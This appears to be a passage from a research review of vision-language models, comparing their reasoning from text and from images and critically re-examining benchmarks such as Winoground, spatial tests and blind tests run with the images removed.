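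Both sets of results favour the format account for written content, because the models could read the words but mostly failed to use them as they would typed ones. In *CrossMath*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for checking this kind of effect. It gives the same problems as text, as an image or as a hybrid of the two, and draws the image in four styles: the original, without a border, on a beige background, and with another font and colour. They conclude that VLMs reason worse from images than from text.

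### Pictures in place of words

Printed words are an unusual kind of image because the model knows a name for every shape on the page. In *TokenSwap*, Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026) replaced words in MMLU questions with pictures of what the words refer to, so a question about cards would show a picture of cards instead of the word. They tested 42 models on 1,516 such questions, with an average of 4.6 pictures each. Every model did worse with the pictures, by an average of 19.6 points, and the drop ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B.

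Hua and colleagues used two controls to narrow down the cause. In the first, they kept all the words and added blank white images the same size as the pictures. Scores stayed within a point of those for text alone, so the extra visual tokens alone did not cause the loss. In the second, they replaced each word with an image of that word. This lowered scores much less than the pictures did, so most of the loss came from recognising what the pictures showed.

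Part of that loss comes from the benchmark itself. Two people asked to pick out the intended concept from each picture were right 92.0% and 89.2% of the time. If their mistakes were spread evenly, about a third of the questions would contain at least one picture that a person would misread. The filtering also favoured text, because the researchers kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash answered correctly in text form. With GPT-5 mini as the filter, Gemini 3 Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points, though the ranking of nine models stayed the same.

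Models trained for extended reasoning lost 10.1 points on average, while the others lost 25.5. Asking a model to think step by step did not reliably shrink the gap. It widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for the 8B version. So short answers explain less of the loss here than on GSM8K. Adding questions with pictures to training did shrink the gap compared with adding the same questions as text, from 26.8 points to 16.7 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

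The size of a model's gap also depends heavily on the test. Hua and colleagues compared eight models on their benchmark and on SEAM, which uses chess positions, chemical structures, music and graphs. The models' performance with images was strongly correlated between the two tests (0.91), but the size of their gaps was not (−0.03).

Scores on school maths problems can fall much further when the drawing leaves out the words. GPT-5.2 solved GSM8K problems as well from images of the text as from the text. *GSM8K-V* (2025) turns the same set of problems into drawn scenes, and the model has to work out the quantities from what is shown. One leading model's score fell from 95.68% on the text to 59.06% on the scenes, and the best open model, Kimi-K2.6, reached 47.34%. The scenes require more than reading, such as connecting information across several pictures, so the gap is not purely due to format.

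### Counting and locating

In *Can Vision-Language Models Solve Visual Math Equations?*, Choudhury, Wang and colleagues drew equations with object icons as the variables and repeated each icon to show its coefficient, so that three apples stand for 3x. Models that solved the written equations failed on the drawn ones. Counting was the main bottleneck, even when the icons were familiar objects that the models recognised correctly.

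The most recent test of locating is the one from *Lost in the Grid*, in which a model has to give the row and column of a marked cell on a Sokoban board, with or without numbers along the edges. These are the shares of correct answers for five more models, in percent:

| Model | Plain picture | Picture with numbers | Text grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 | 97.9 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
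| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 | 88.8 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 | 82.9 | 24.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 5.8 | 28.7 | 24.6 |

The three open models did better with the numbered picture than with the text grid, by 58 points in the case of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. Models have to count positions in a text grid too if its rows and columns are unnumbered. Part of these models' apparent visual weakness is therefore a weakness at counting positions in any form. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct also named the object in a marked cell more accurately from pictures (62.1%) than from text (27.5%).

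But the numbers don't remove the visual part of the problem. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct located 81.2% of cells in unnumbered text and only 29.6% in unnumbered pictures. For models like this, the format account explains why a label helps so much, but the failure to place an unlabelled mark is still a weakness in vision or in the use of visual information. That weakness is now small in the best models. Without the numbers, GPT-6.1 lost 8.2 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash lost 2.9.

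Those scores don't show how the newest models would do on the squares. Finding one marked cell is easier than copying 225 cells, and a Sokoban board is made of walls, boxes and floor tiles that a model can name. Gemini 3 Thinking did best on the sparse grids, where most of the black squares stood apart like separate objects, and it failed once they merged into shapes with no name.

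## Tasks run in both directions between words and pictures

A model that can find the right caption for a photograph should also be able to find the right photograph for a caption. If it does one much better than the other, a language prior may be helping or misleading it in only one direction. The scores could also differ because one direction is harder or because the researchers mark it more strictly.

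### Choosing a caption and choosing a photograph

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of this kind and has 400 examples. Each has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model cannot solve an example just by recognising the objects, because both captions name the same ones.

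The models give every pair of photograph and caption a number, s, for how well the two match. If caption C_0 belongs to image I_0 and caption C_1 to image I_1, an example yields three scores:

- Text score: the model picks the right caption for each photograph, so s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_1, I_0) and s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_0, I_1).
- Image score: the model picks the right photograph for each caption, so s(C_0, I_0) > s(C_0, I_1) and s(C_1, I_1) > s(C_1, I_0).
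- Group score: all four inequalities hold.

The text and image scores are named for what the model chooses, not what it receives, so they are easy to confuse. A model that gave each image-caption pair a random number would get 25% on each score. It would get 16.7% on the group score, because the two correct pairs would need the two highest of the four numbers, which happens one time in six.

These are the results in percent for people and for four of the models:

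| | Text score | Image score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5 | 88.5 | 85.5 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.0 | 14.0 | 10.5 |
| VinVL | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| FLAVA (matching version) | 32.3 | 20.5 | 14.3 |
| CLIP | 30.8 | 10.5 | 8.0 |
| Random numbers | 25.0 | 25.0 | 16.7 |

All 19 model versions did better at choosing captions than at choosing photographs, and none reached chance when choosing photographs. People scored almost the same in both directions, and the same scoring rule applied to both, so the asymmetry must come from the models.

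A preference for natural-sounding captions can't explain why the text score was higher, though. A model that prefers the same caption for both photographs gets one right and one wrong and receives no credit, so this preference would lower the text score. Thrush and colleagues also found only weak correlations, none larger than 0.07, between how predictable a caption was and how highly a model scored it. A preference for one of the photographs fits better. A model that gives the same photograph the higher number with either caption gets no credit on the image score, which is how that score can fall below chance. When both photographs came from the same series, most of the models had a group score of 0%.

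### Dividing by how common the caption is

A VLM that writes text can do the same task without a special matching score. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, used the probability P(t|i) that a model would write caption t when it sees image i. (They average over the words, so that long captions don't lose out for being long.) Bayes' rule shows what this probability contains:

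P(t|i) = P(i|t) × P(t) / P(i)

When a model compares two captions for one photograph, P(i), how common the photograph is, is the same for both. P(t) differs, which favors the caption that is more common in the training data. When the model compares two photographs for one caption, P(t) cancels. The remaining source of bias is P(i), which Lin and colleagues assume is roughly equal for the two photographs.

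Their correction divides by the prior:

score = P(t|i) / P(t)^α

The value of α sets how much of the prior is removed, from none at α = 0 to all of it at α = 1. The formula follows from assuming that a given caption goes with the same kinds of picture in training and in the test, and that only the frequency of captions differs. If every caption in the test is equally likely to be the right one, as in *Winoground*, the best choice is α = 1. To estimate P(t), Lin and colleagues give the model one to three images of random noise and record the probability it assigns to the caption. This worked as well as averaging over thousands of training images.

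An invented example shows the effect. Picture A shows a cup under a table, and picture B shows a cup on a table.

| Caption | P(t) | P(t\|A) | P(t\|B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a cup on a table" | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.030 |
| "a cup under a table" | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |

For picture A, the model chooses "a cup on a table", because 0.008 is more than 0.004. That is wrong, although the picture did make the common caption a little less likely than usual and the rare one four times as likely. Dividing by P(t) gives 0.8 and 4, so the model now chooses correctly. Any α above about 0.3 is enough to correct the choice. For picture B, the common caption scores higher both before the division and after it (3 against 0.5).

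The uncorrected model already chooses the right photograph for each caption. It gives "a cup under a table" a higher probability for picture A (0.004 against 0.0005) and "a cup on a table" a higher probability for picture B (0.030 against 0.008). Dividing both values for a caption by the same P(t) does not change which picture scores higher. On this example the uncorrected model has a text score of 0 and an image score of 1, and the whole difference comes from the language prior.

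Lin and colleagues found this pattern most clearly on EqBen, a benchmark with the same design as *Winoground*. LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM from 2023, had a text score of 25.7% and an image score of 42.1%. Setting α = 1 raised the text score to 42.9%, which closed the gap. On *Winoground*, the two scores were already nearly equal, at 36.3% and 37.0%, and the correction raised the text score to 44.3%.

The correction can't change an image score, so LLaVA-1.5 still failed on 63% of the *Winoground* examples when it had to choose the photograph that matched a caption. Common captions have no advantage in this task, so these failures have another cause. On COCO, a large set of captioned photographs, BLIP (an open model from 2022) ranked a correct caption first 19.7% of the time without the correction and 46.2% of the time with α = 1. BLIP's separately trained matching component did so 71.9% of the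 time. For ranking photographs, the uncorrected probability scored 55.6%, about the same as the matching component's 54.8%.

The correction also lowers accuracy when the prior is useful. In part of the ARO benchmark, the false captions are scrambled sentences, which a model can reject as unlikely English. Removing the prior there lowered BLIP's accuracy from 99.5% to 44.5%. Even on the SugarCrepe benchmark, whose false captions are plausible, α = 1 lowered accuracy on one subset from 93.3% to 83.2%, while a tuned value raised it to 95.1%. Tuning α requires labelled examples, so the method doesn't tell a user how far to trust the prior on a new kind of question.

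### Spatial relations only

*Winoground* covers every kind of meaning that word order can change. In *Understanding Space Is Rocket Science*, Hoehing, Rushe and colleagues (2025) kept the two-way design but tested only spatial relations, such as left and right, above and below, and near and far. They took new photographs so that models could not have seen them in training. Many of the left-right pairs are a photograph and its mirror image, so only the arrangement differs.

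They asked four separate questions per example, two about captions and two about photographs, and report the share of examples with all four right:

| | All four right, in percent |
|---|---|
| People | 95 |
| o4-mini | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83 |
| GPT-4o, asked to reason first | 51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, asked to reason first | 44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20 |
| GPT-4o | 19 |
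| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0 |

GPT-4o's score of 19% is above chance, since four coin flips all come out right only 6.25% of the time. Hoehing and colleagues conclude that models without extended reasoning do no better than guessing, but they put chance at 17%, which is the figure for comparing four random numbers.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B's 0% is lower than random guessing would produce. The right answer was always the first option in two of the questions and the second option in the other two, so a model that always answers "first" gets a combined score of 0, as does one that always picks the more natural-sounding caption. The score doesn't distinguish between these habits, and only the preference for natural-sounding captions involves expectations about space.

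The large effect of reasoning suggests that the errors do not come from perception. Hoehing and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o4-mini to draw boxes around the two objects in the left-right photographs. GPT-4o arranged the boxes correctly 91 to 96% of the time, depending on which object the prompt named first, and o4-mini did so 96 to 97% of the time. On the matching questions about the same photographs, GPT-4o got 8% of examples fully right and o4-mini got 97%. GPT-4o could report where the objects were and still fail to use that information in its choice, which fits the unused-information account.

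### From a place to a view and back

In the tests so far, both directions use the same pairs and the same marking rule. The room experiment by Zhang and colleagues also has opposed tasks, but they require different kinds of answer. In "location to view", the model has to work out what it would see from a given position and heading, and in "view to location" it has to work out where the viewer is from a given view. In "action to view", it has to work out the view at the end of a series of moves and turns, and in "view to action" it has to work out the moves and turns that lead to a given view.

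These are the scores in percent, from the text log and then from the images, when a script had explored the rooms:

| Model | Location to view | View to location | Action to view | View to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.8 → 50.3 | 89.2 → 65.6 | 89.0 → 54.5 | 76.0 → 49.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.7 → 70.4 | 80.0 → 57.0 | 87.5 → 49.0 | 75.7 → 58.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.2 → 44.7 | 70.7 → 54.8 | 77.7 → 40.8 | 59.0 → 15.7 |
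| Qwen3-VL (235B) | 42.5 → 27.3 | 54.6 → 40.8 | 50.0 → 16.7 | 17.7 → 4.7 |
| GLM-4.6V | 27.0 → 20.0 | 35.7 → 33.6 | 25.3 → 19.0 | 4.7 → 2.7 |

The columns are not directly comparable because the tasks are scored differently. In "action to view", half the credit is for the object's direction and half for its distance. In "view to location", credit depends on how close the model's coordinates are to the true ones, so a rough guess earns something. Every model's score for "view to action" corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 300, which suggests that a plan earns full credit or none. The difference matters for GLM-4.6V, which scored 33.6% at "view to location" and 2.7% at "view to action" from images but probably understood little in either case.

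The change from text to images is a better measure, because the marking rule stays the same. GPT-5.2 lost 44.5 points on "location to view" and 23.6 on "view to location", while Gemini 3 Pro showed the opposite pattern, losing 15.3 and 23.0. On the action tasks, both models lost more when predicting the view than when choosing the actions (34.5 against 26.7 for GPT-5.2, and 38.5 against 17.7 for Gemini 3 Pro), but Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more when choosing the actions (43.3 against 36.9). If one direction exposed a general weakness in using pictures, all the models should lose more in that direction.

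GPT-5.2 was 15 points better at "view to location" than at "location to view" with the scripted images, but 19 points worse when it chose its own route. Gemini 3 Pro was about 13 points better at "location to view" both times. A prior that favours one direction should not depend on who picked the route, so the gap between GPT-5.2's scores probably reflects what it saw along the way.

The three people in the experiment scored 100% on "location to view" and 86.7% on "view to location" when working from images. With measuring instruments, they still scored only 93.4% on "view to location", so some of the apparent asymmetry in the models probably comes from the task or its marking.

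### Building a layout and describing one

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on layouts made of keyboard characters instead of images. Each layout has two to eight objects and up to twelve relations, such as "upper-left of". GPT-4.1 scored 19 points lower when drawing a layout from a description than when describing a finished one. As in the room experiment, the two directions are scored differently.

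The gap in scores is therefore hard to interpret, but poor drawing does lower accuracy. GPT-4.1 answered 85.8% of questions about a layout correctly from the description alone, and 92.8% when it also received the correct drawing. When it made its own drawing before answering, it scored 83.8%.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model, Qwen3-30B, on 4,000 examples of drawing, of describing, or of both. These are its scores in percent:

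| Training | Drawing | Describing | Questions answered from a description |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.2 | 55.8 | 75.0 |
| Drawing | 67.9 | 53.5 | 82.2 |
| Describing | 24.1 | 66.5 | 73.7 |
| Both | 64.6 | 68.4 | 82.7 |

After training on drawing, the model went from being 27 points worse at drawing than at describing to being 14 points better. The original gap was therefore at least partly due to a lack of practice, since ordinary training text probably contains many more descriptions than character drawings that satisfy a list of relations. The results show no sign that the model had a prior about where things should be, but Huang and colleagues did not test for one.

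Training on drawing also helped the model answer questions about descriptions when it drew nothing. Huang and colleagues conclude that learning to build layouts is necessary for skills that carry over to other tests, but their results on three outside benchmarks support this only in part. On StepGame, which asks for directions after a chain of steps, training on drawing raised the score by 9.9 points and training on describing lowered it by 6.1. On a route-finding task, the two kinds of training added 17.0 and 10.7 points respectively. On SpartQA, which has long spatial questions in ordinary prose, they added 43.3 and 44.2, so describing alone helped just as much. Since both gains on SpartQA were more than 40 points from a starting score of 26.5%, the untrained model was probably also failing for some simpler reason, such as not knowing what form the answers should take.

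### Drawing from the viewer's side or the object's

Image generators turn words into pictures, so researchers can change the wording of a prompt while keeping the target picture the same. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,200 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair describe the same layout, but one gives positions as the viewer sees them and the other gives them from the standpoint of an object in the scene. For example, if a person faces the viewer, "chopsticks in his left hand" and "chopsticks on the right of the picture" describe the same position.

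All 22 generators did worse with the object-based prompts, and their average fell from 26.5% to 15.4%. Gu and colleagues report this 11.1-point drop as a relative drop of 41.8%. GPT-Image-2 fell from 68.2% to 38.2%, and Seedream 5.0 from 64.1% to 44.3%. The gap came mostly from placement. The generators put the objects in the right places for 55.1% of the viewer-based prompts and 31.8% of the object-based ones, but drew them facing the right way about equally often (35.7% and 34.3%).

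The size of the gap depends on where the object's own left or right falls in the picture. These are the placement scores for left and right, in percent:

| The object's own left or right falls on | Viewer-based prompt | Object-based prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The same side of the picture | 66.0 | 60.6 |
| Another axis, such as nearer or farther | 59.6 | 40.1 |
| The opposite side of the picture | 68.5 | 18.8 |

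Marking and difficulty can't easily explain the last row, because both columns required the same picture, and the generators produced it more than two thirds of the time when the prompt used the viewer's terms. Where the object's left and right were the reverse of the viewer's, 74.1% of the pictures from object-based prompts had the target on the side that the word names for the viewer, whereas confusion alone would have scattered the errors. These generators seem to read "left" as the left of the picture by default, which is a prior about the wording.

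The figure of 74.1% may overstate the habit, because the placement score doesn't account for which way the object faces in the picture. For example, a prompt might ask for a man facing the viewer with a cup on his left. If the generator wrongly draws him from behind but puts the cup on his actual left, the cup appears on the left of the picture and is scored as misplaced. The generators often drew objects facing the wrong way, so this may explain some of the errors. But GPT-Image-2 got the facing direction right for 80.6% of the simplest object-based prompts, and its placement score on those prompts was still 27 points lower than with the viewer's terms.

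One remedy is to have a language model restate the prompt in the viewer's terms before passing it to the generator. Across three generators and 120 prompts, this raised the average score only from 25.0% to 28.0%. On prompts that required two changes of viewpoint in a row, it lowered the score from 13.3% to 10.8%. Gu and colleagues reached 29.2% by also having a VLM compare the new picture with the original and keep it only if the placement had improved. The same three generators averaged about 45% on the full benchmark's viewer-based prompts, so the rewriting probably often got the conversion wrong or lost other details of the scene.

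Scoring pictures automatically adds its own errors. Gu and colleagues used a pipeline of programs that locate the objects and estimate their depth, and it agreed with human judges on 87.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for a VLM judge alone. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Show, Don't Tell*, ran into the same problem when they compared image generators that answer spatial questions by drawing with VLMs that answer in words. They told the generators exactly how to mark an answer, for example as a point or a path, then converted the mark into the format the original test expects and scored both kinds of model by the same rule. When they used a VLM to read the drawings instead, the scores and the ranking of the models changed.

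Under the fixed rules, the generators were competitive on questions that can be answered by marking the picture, and the VLMs were clearly better at questions that combine several relations. Wang, Yao and colleagues traced most of the generators' failures to wrong spatial answers rather than to drawings that the programs could not read. Because the comparison changes both the model and the form of the answer, it can't show how much the form matters for any one model.

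### Predicting a change and inferring one

*SpatialProbe* (Yang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open VLMs with 3 to 32 billion parameters in both directions, using simulated pictures of objects on a table and probes trained to read spatial properties from the models' internal vectors. In the forward test, the model gets one picture and a text description of a change that the picture does not show, such as a mug moving to the right, and the probe looks for the mug's new position. In the inverse test, the model gets pictures from before and after the change, and the probe looks for what happened, such as the direction of the movement.

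Each test has its own control. A probe could pick up the mug's new position from the words of the description, so the forward score subtracts how often the probe finds the "new" answer when the description moves a different object and the mug stays where it is. In the inverse test, a single picture can reveal part of the change, so the score subtracts how well a probe can infer the change from the more revealing picture alone.

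The models could both predict the result of a movement and infer a movement from two pictures. In the forward test, the score was close to zero at the mug's own visual tokens, 12.2 points at the word "mug" in the question, and 27.6 points at the last token before the answer. In the inverse test, the direction of the movement could already be read from the encoder's output for the two pictures, with a score 43.3 points above the control. The distance became readable only inside the language model. Because the two tests have different controls, the higher score in the inverse test is not evidence that inferring a movement is easier than predicting one. It is more useful to compare where the information appears. The encoder supplies both positions in the inverse test, but the language model has to work out the new position in the forward test.

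Results for rotation were poor in both directions. Describing a rotation in words hardly changed what the probes could read (0.6 points at the object's name and 4.7 at the last token). From two pictures, the probes could hardly recover the axis of a rotation or which way it went, and they could recover the angle only for the smallest turns, 30 degrees. The weakness is therefore in rotation itself, and it matches the trouble that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had with facing directions in the room experiment.

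The models seem to fill the gap with a default, treating any rotation as a reversal, which is correct for a half turn. Their internal vectors shifted in the same way after a rotation as after a movement that left the answer unchanged, which suggests that the models register that something happened to the object but not what. When Yang and colleagues also stated in words which way the object faced before the rotation, accuracy rose by 50.7 points for half turns and fell by 3.3 points for quarter turns. This default is projected structure, and it appears even when the text gives the starting direction and the model has nothing to perceive.

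Models show a similar default when asked about what is plainly in the picture. When Yang and colleagues asked which of two cubes was above the other, the models were right 90.0% of the time if the upper cube also appeared higher in the image, and 34.8% of the time if it did not. Probes recovered the true relation from the models' vectors 81 to 96% of the time. The answers followed height in the image even when the vectors contained the real arrangement, much as the image generators followed the left and right of the picture.

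Yang and colleagues edited these vectors to check whether the answers depend on them. Pushing the object's visual tokens towards "above" or "below" changed the answer to match about 37 percentage points more often than a random edit of the same size. For the direction an object faces, the effect was 14.8 points, and it fell to 4.9 when the question described a change to the scene. So when a model has to imagine a change, it still uses position but mostly stops using facing direction.

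The same weakness appeared when the models had to plan actions for a simulated robot arm that moves and turns objects. Of the 18 open models, 17 got movements right more often than rotations. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open model, completed 22.9% of the 48 tasks that every model attempted, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 54.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Yang and colleagues could not probe the two closed models, so it is unknown whether GPT-6 Astra represents rotations better or compensates by reasoning in words.

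## Answering with no image

A blind test runs a benchmark without its images, so the score measures how well a model does using only its language prior. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* traces the idea to Goyal and colleagues (2017), who showed that models trained to answer questions about pictures could often answer without them. They rebalanced the dataset with pairs of images that have different answers to the same question.

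### Descriptions of absent pictures

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models with no picture attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including X-rays, satellite views, circuit diagrams and handwriting. GPT-5 judged the replies, and any that neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty counted as a "mirage".

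The tested models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 (all from 2025), produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. When asked what kind of building a floor plan showed, but given no plan, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a church and listed room labels such as chancel, nave and vestry. The whole layout came from what the model knew about churches.

The rate depends on the prompt. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised it to 90–100% for most models. Models acknowledged missing pictures more often in the companies' chat interfaces than through the programming interfaces that Asadi and colleagues used for the main test, but this difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment. The 60% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often this happens in everyday use.

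Asadi and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro that an image was attached, without attaching one, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image. Answers naming a disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals. Few people ask for a diagnosis of a healthy mole, and a prior of this kind reflects which pictures people tend to ask about, not simply which cases are most ordinary.

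### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also tested four models without images on six benchmarks, three medical and three general. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, with the medical ones at the upper end.

For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues also give the number of questions answered correctly without images. These counts yield the following accuracies, in percent, with the share kept in brackets:

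| Model | MicroVQA (microscopy) | MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | MMMU-Pro (university subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8 blind, 61.5 with images (71) | 43.9 blind, 65.5 with images (67) | 47.9 blind, 76.0 with images (63) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 blind, 63.5 with images (71) | 49.2 blind, 65.9 with images (75) | 49.6 blind, 68.0 with images (73) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 blind, 68.8 with images (47) | 37.9 blind, 77.8 with images (49) | 44.6 blind, 81.0 with images (55) |

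Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with images and lowest without them on all three benchmarks, so its lead came entirely from the images. On the first two benchmarks, adding images raised its score by more points than it scored without them. This conflicts with Asadi and colleagues' statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them for every model on every benchmark. The discrepancy may arise because the counts come from separate runs.

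The share of accuracy kept without images also overstates how well a model guesses, because it doesn't account for chance. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images, so a model that scored 70% with images would keep 71% of that accuracy by flipping a coin.

Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The radiologists had not trained on the benchmark's questions, so the comparison is a poor measure of medical skill. But it does show that many of the answers can be predicted from patterns in the questions and answer options.

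Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks they tried when they told it the image had been removed and asked for its best guess than when they removed the image without telling it. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. They suggest that a model that assumes an image is present uses cues that it does not use when it knows it is guessing. One model and one change of prompt are limited evidence for this, and greater caution could produce the same drop. Either way, benchmark designers who screen out guessable questions by asking a model to guess will probably miss some.

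### What a blind score leaves open

High accuracy without images shows that many of a benchmark's questions can be guessed, but not that a model ignores the images when it has them. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly without images and 95 with them. It might have guessed the same 70 both times and used the images for the other 25, or it might have read all 95 answers from the images. The scores would be the same either way, because the prior and the image lead to the same answers on the guessable questions. Asadi and colleagues state that they do not claim models never use images.

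The paper's own method for cleaning benchmarks, B-Clean, gives evidence that models use the images. It removes every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. A model that ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers would score zero on the remaining questions. On MMMU-Pro, the three models scored 67.1 to 72.8% on these, so the images must have determined most of the answers. On MicroVQA they scored 15.4 to 23.2%, about what random choice among five options would give.

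B-Clean removed about three quarters of the questions in each benchmark, but that doesn't mean three quarters could be answered without the image. If three models each chose at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and B-Clean would remove all of those.

### Spatial questions without the picture

ViewSpatial-Bench has questions about where things are from the camera's viewpoint and from the viewpoint of a person in the picture. In *Allocentric Perceiver*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from early 2025, on these questions without the images. Removing the images lowered accuracy by 14.80% on questions from the camera's viewpoint and raised it by 1.12% on those from the person's viewpoint. InternVL2.5-8B showed a similar pattern.

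They attribute the difference to captions in the training data, which rarely specify whose left or right they mean. On this view, the image misleads the model on object-based questions. The blind test is weak evidence for this. Even with images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored only 36.0%, 35.5% and 26.2% on the three object-based tasks, where guessing gives 25%, so removing the images could not lower its scores much. The 1.12% gain without them is too small to show that the images interfered.

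Their remedy gives a second reason for doubt. Separate programs estimate the objects' 3D positions and convert them to the reference object's point of view, and the VLM answers from the resulting text. This raised average accuracy on object-based questions by 8 to 11 points across four models. Adding the picture back at the last step changed the average by only about 1.5 points. A strongly misleading picture should have done more harm. The main difficulty seems to be converting between viewpoints.

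The viewer-based questions also need splitting up. Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, took the ViewSpatial questions about direction from the camera's viewpoint and separated them by axis. They compared the real picture with a plain grey one and with a real picture that belonged to another question. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores in percent when it chose between two opposite directions. They are averaged over the two correct answers, so that always giving the same answer earns 50%:

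| Direction | Real picture | Grey picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 82.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Above or below | 69.8 | 70.3 | 68.6 |
| In front or behind | 31.6 | 46.3 | 45.7 |

The model needed the picture to tell left from right. For above and below, it scored 70% whichever picture it was given, so that accuracy must come from the question. It answered almost all of the "above" cases correctly and about 40% of the "below" cases. Always answering "above" would score only 50%, so it probably also used the names of the objects (a rug is usually below a lamp).

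The model did worse than chance on front and back with the real picture and close to chance without it, so it was using the picture but drawing the wrong conclusion. The same model correctly judged which object was closer to the camera on another benchmark, and Liao and colleagues suspect that it learned a convention for "front" that conflicts with the one in ViewSpatial. Replacing "front" and "back" with "closer" and "farther" raised its score only from 28.1% to 32.7%, so the wording is not the whole problem. Across 14 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the capable models generally showed the same three patterns, although some smaller ones did not yet reverse front and back.

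A model can answer some spatial questions correctly without the image because one answer is common. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses computer-generated objects built from blocks. Without images, all three models in its blind test answered 3 to every question about the number of visible floors and were right 43% of the time. On another task they always answered 0 and were right 51% of the time. In a multiple-choice version of a question about an object's volume, the correct answer was always the third of five options, and Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model, scored 100% without images.

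Training models to reason step by step does not remove the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that these models still did well on average on spatial questions when a grey image replaced the real one, which suggests that they inferred answers from the questions.

### Four phrasings of the same question

*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* takes 540 images from 21 public benchmarks, including 94 in a category for spatial and scene questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote four new questions for each image. The first was a rewrite of the original question, the second combined simpler questions about what the image shows, the third combined such questions with the original, and the fourth was based on the image alone. Models had to write their own answers instead of picking from a list, and another model judged whether the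 answers were correct.

The researchers tested eleven models with the images and six smaller open models without them. These are the six models' scores, in percent, on the original questions and on those written from the image alone:

| Model | Original, with image | Original, blind | From image alone, with image | From image alone, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3 | 8.7 | 42.0 | 3.9 |
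| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.2 | 6.7 | 15.9 | 3.7 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 49.8 | 5.2 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 8B | 47.2 | 7.0 | 13.2 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 4B | 45.7 | 5.6 | 12.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 39.8 | 5.4 | 15.2 | 2.6 |

Blind accuracy was between 1 and 9% for every model and every phrasing, while Asadi and colleagues report 70 to 80%. Much of the difference is probably due to the open-ended answers, since even the original questions, which came from public benchmarks, were almost impossible to guess in this form. The two studies also tested different models. The researchers did not run the larger proprietary models blind, partly because of cost, so it is unknown how well those models would guess.

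Models score lower on the new questions than on the original ones mainly because the new questions are harder, although the researchers interpret the fall as a sign that models rely on the wording. In their blind test, Qwen3.5-9B could answer only 8.7% of the original questions without the image, so lost shortcuts can explain at most a third of its 27-point drop. Some of the new questions were also flawed, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers that Gemini had written for the questions based on the image alone, compared with 12 to 22% for the other three kinds. Qwen3.5-9B scored 42.0% on these questions, which contradicts the researchers' summary that open models reach only 10 to 16%. Its score was higher than any proprietary model's, the best of which was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 35.9%.

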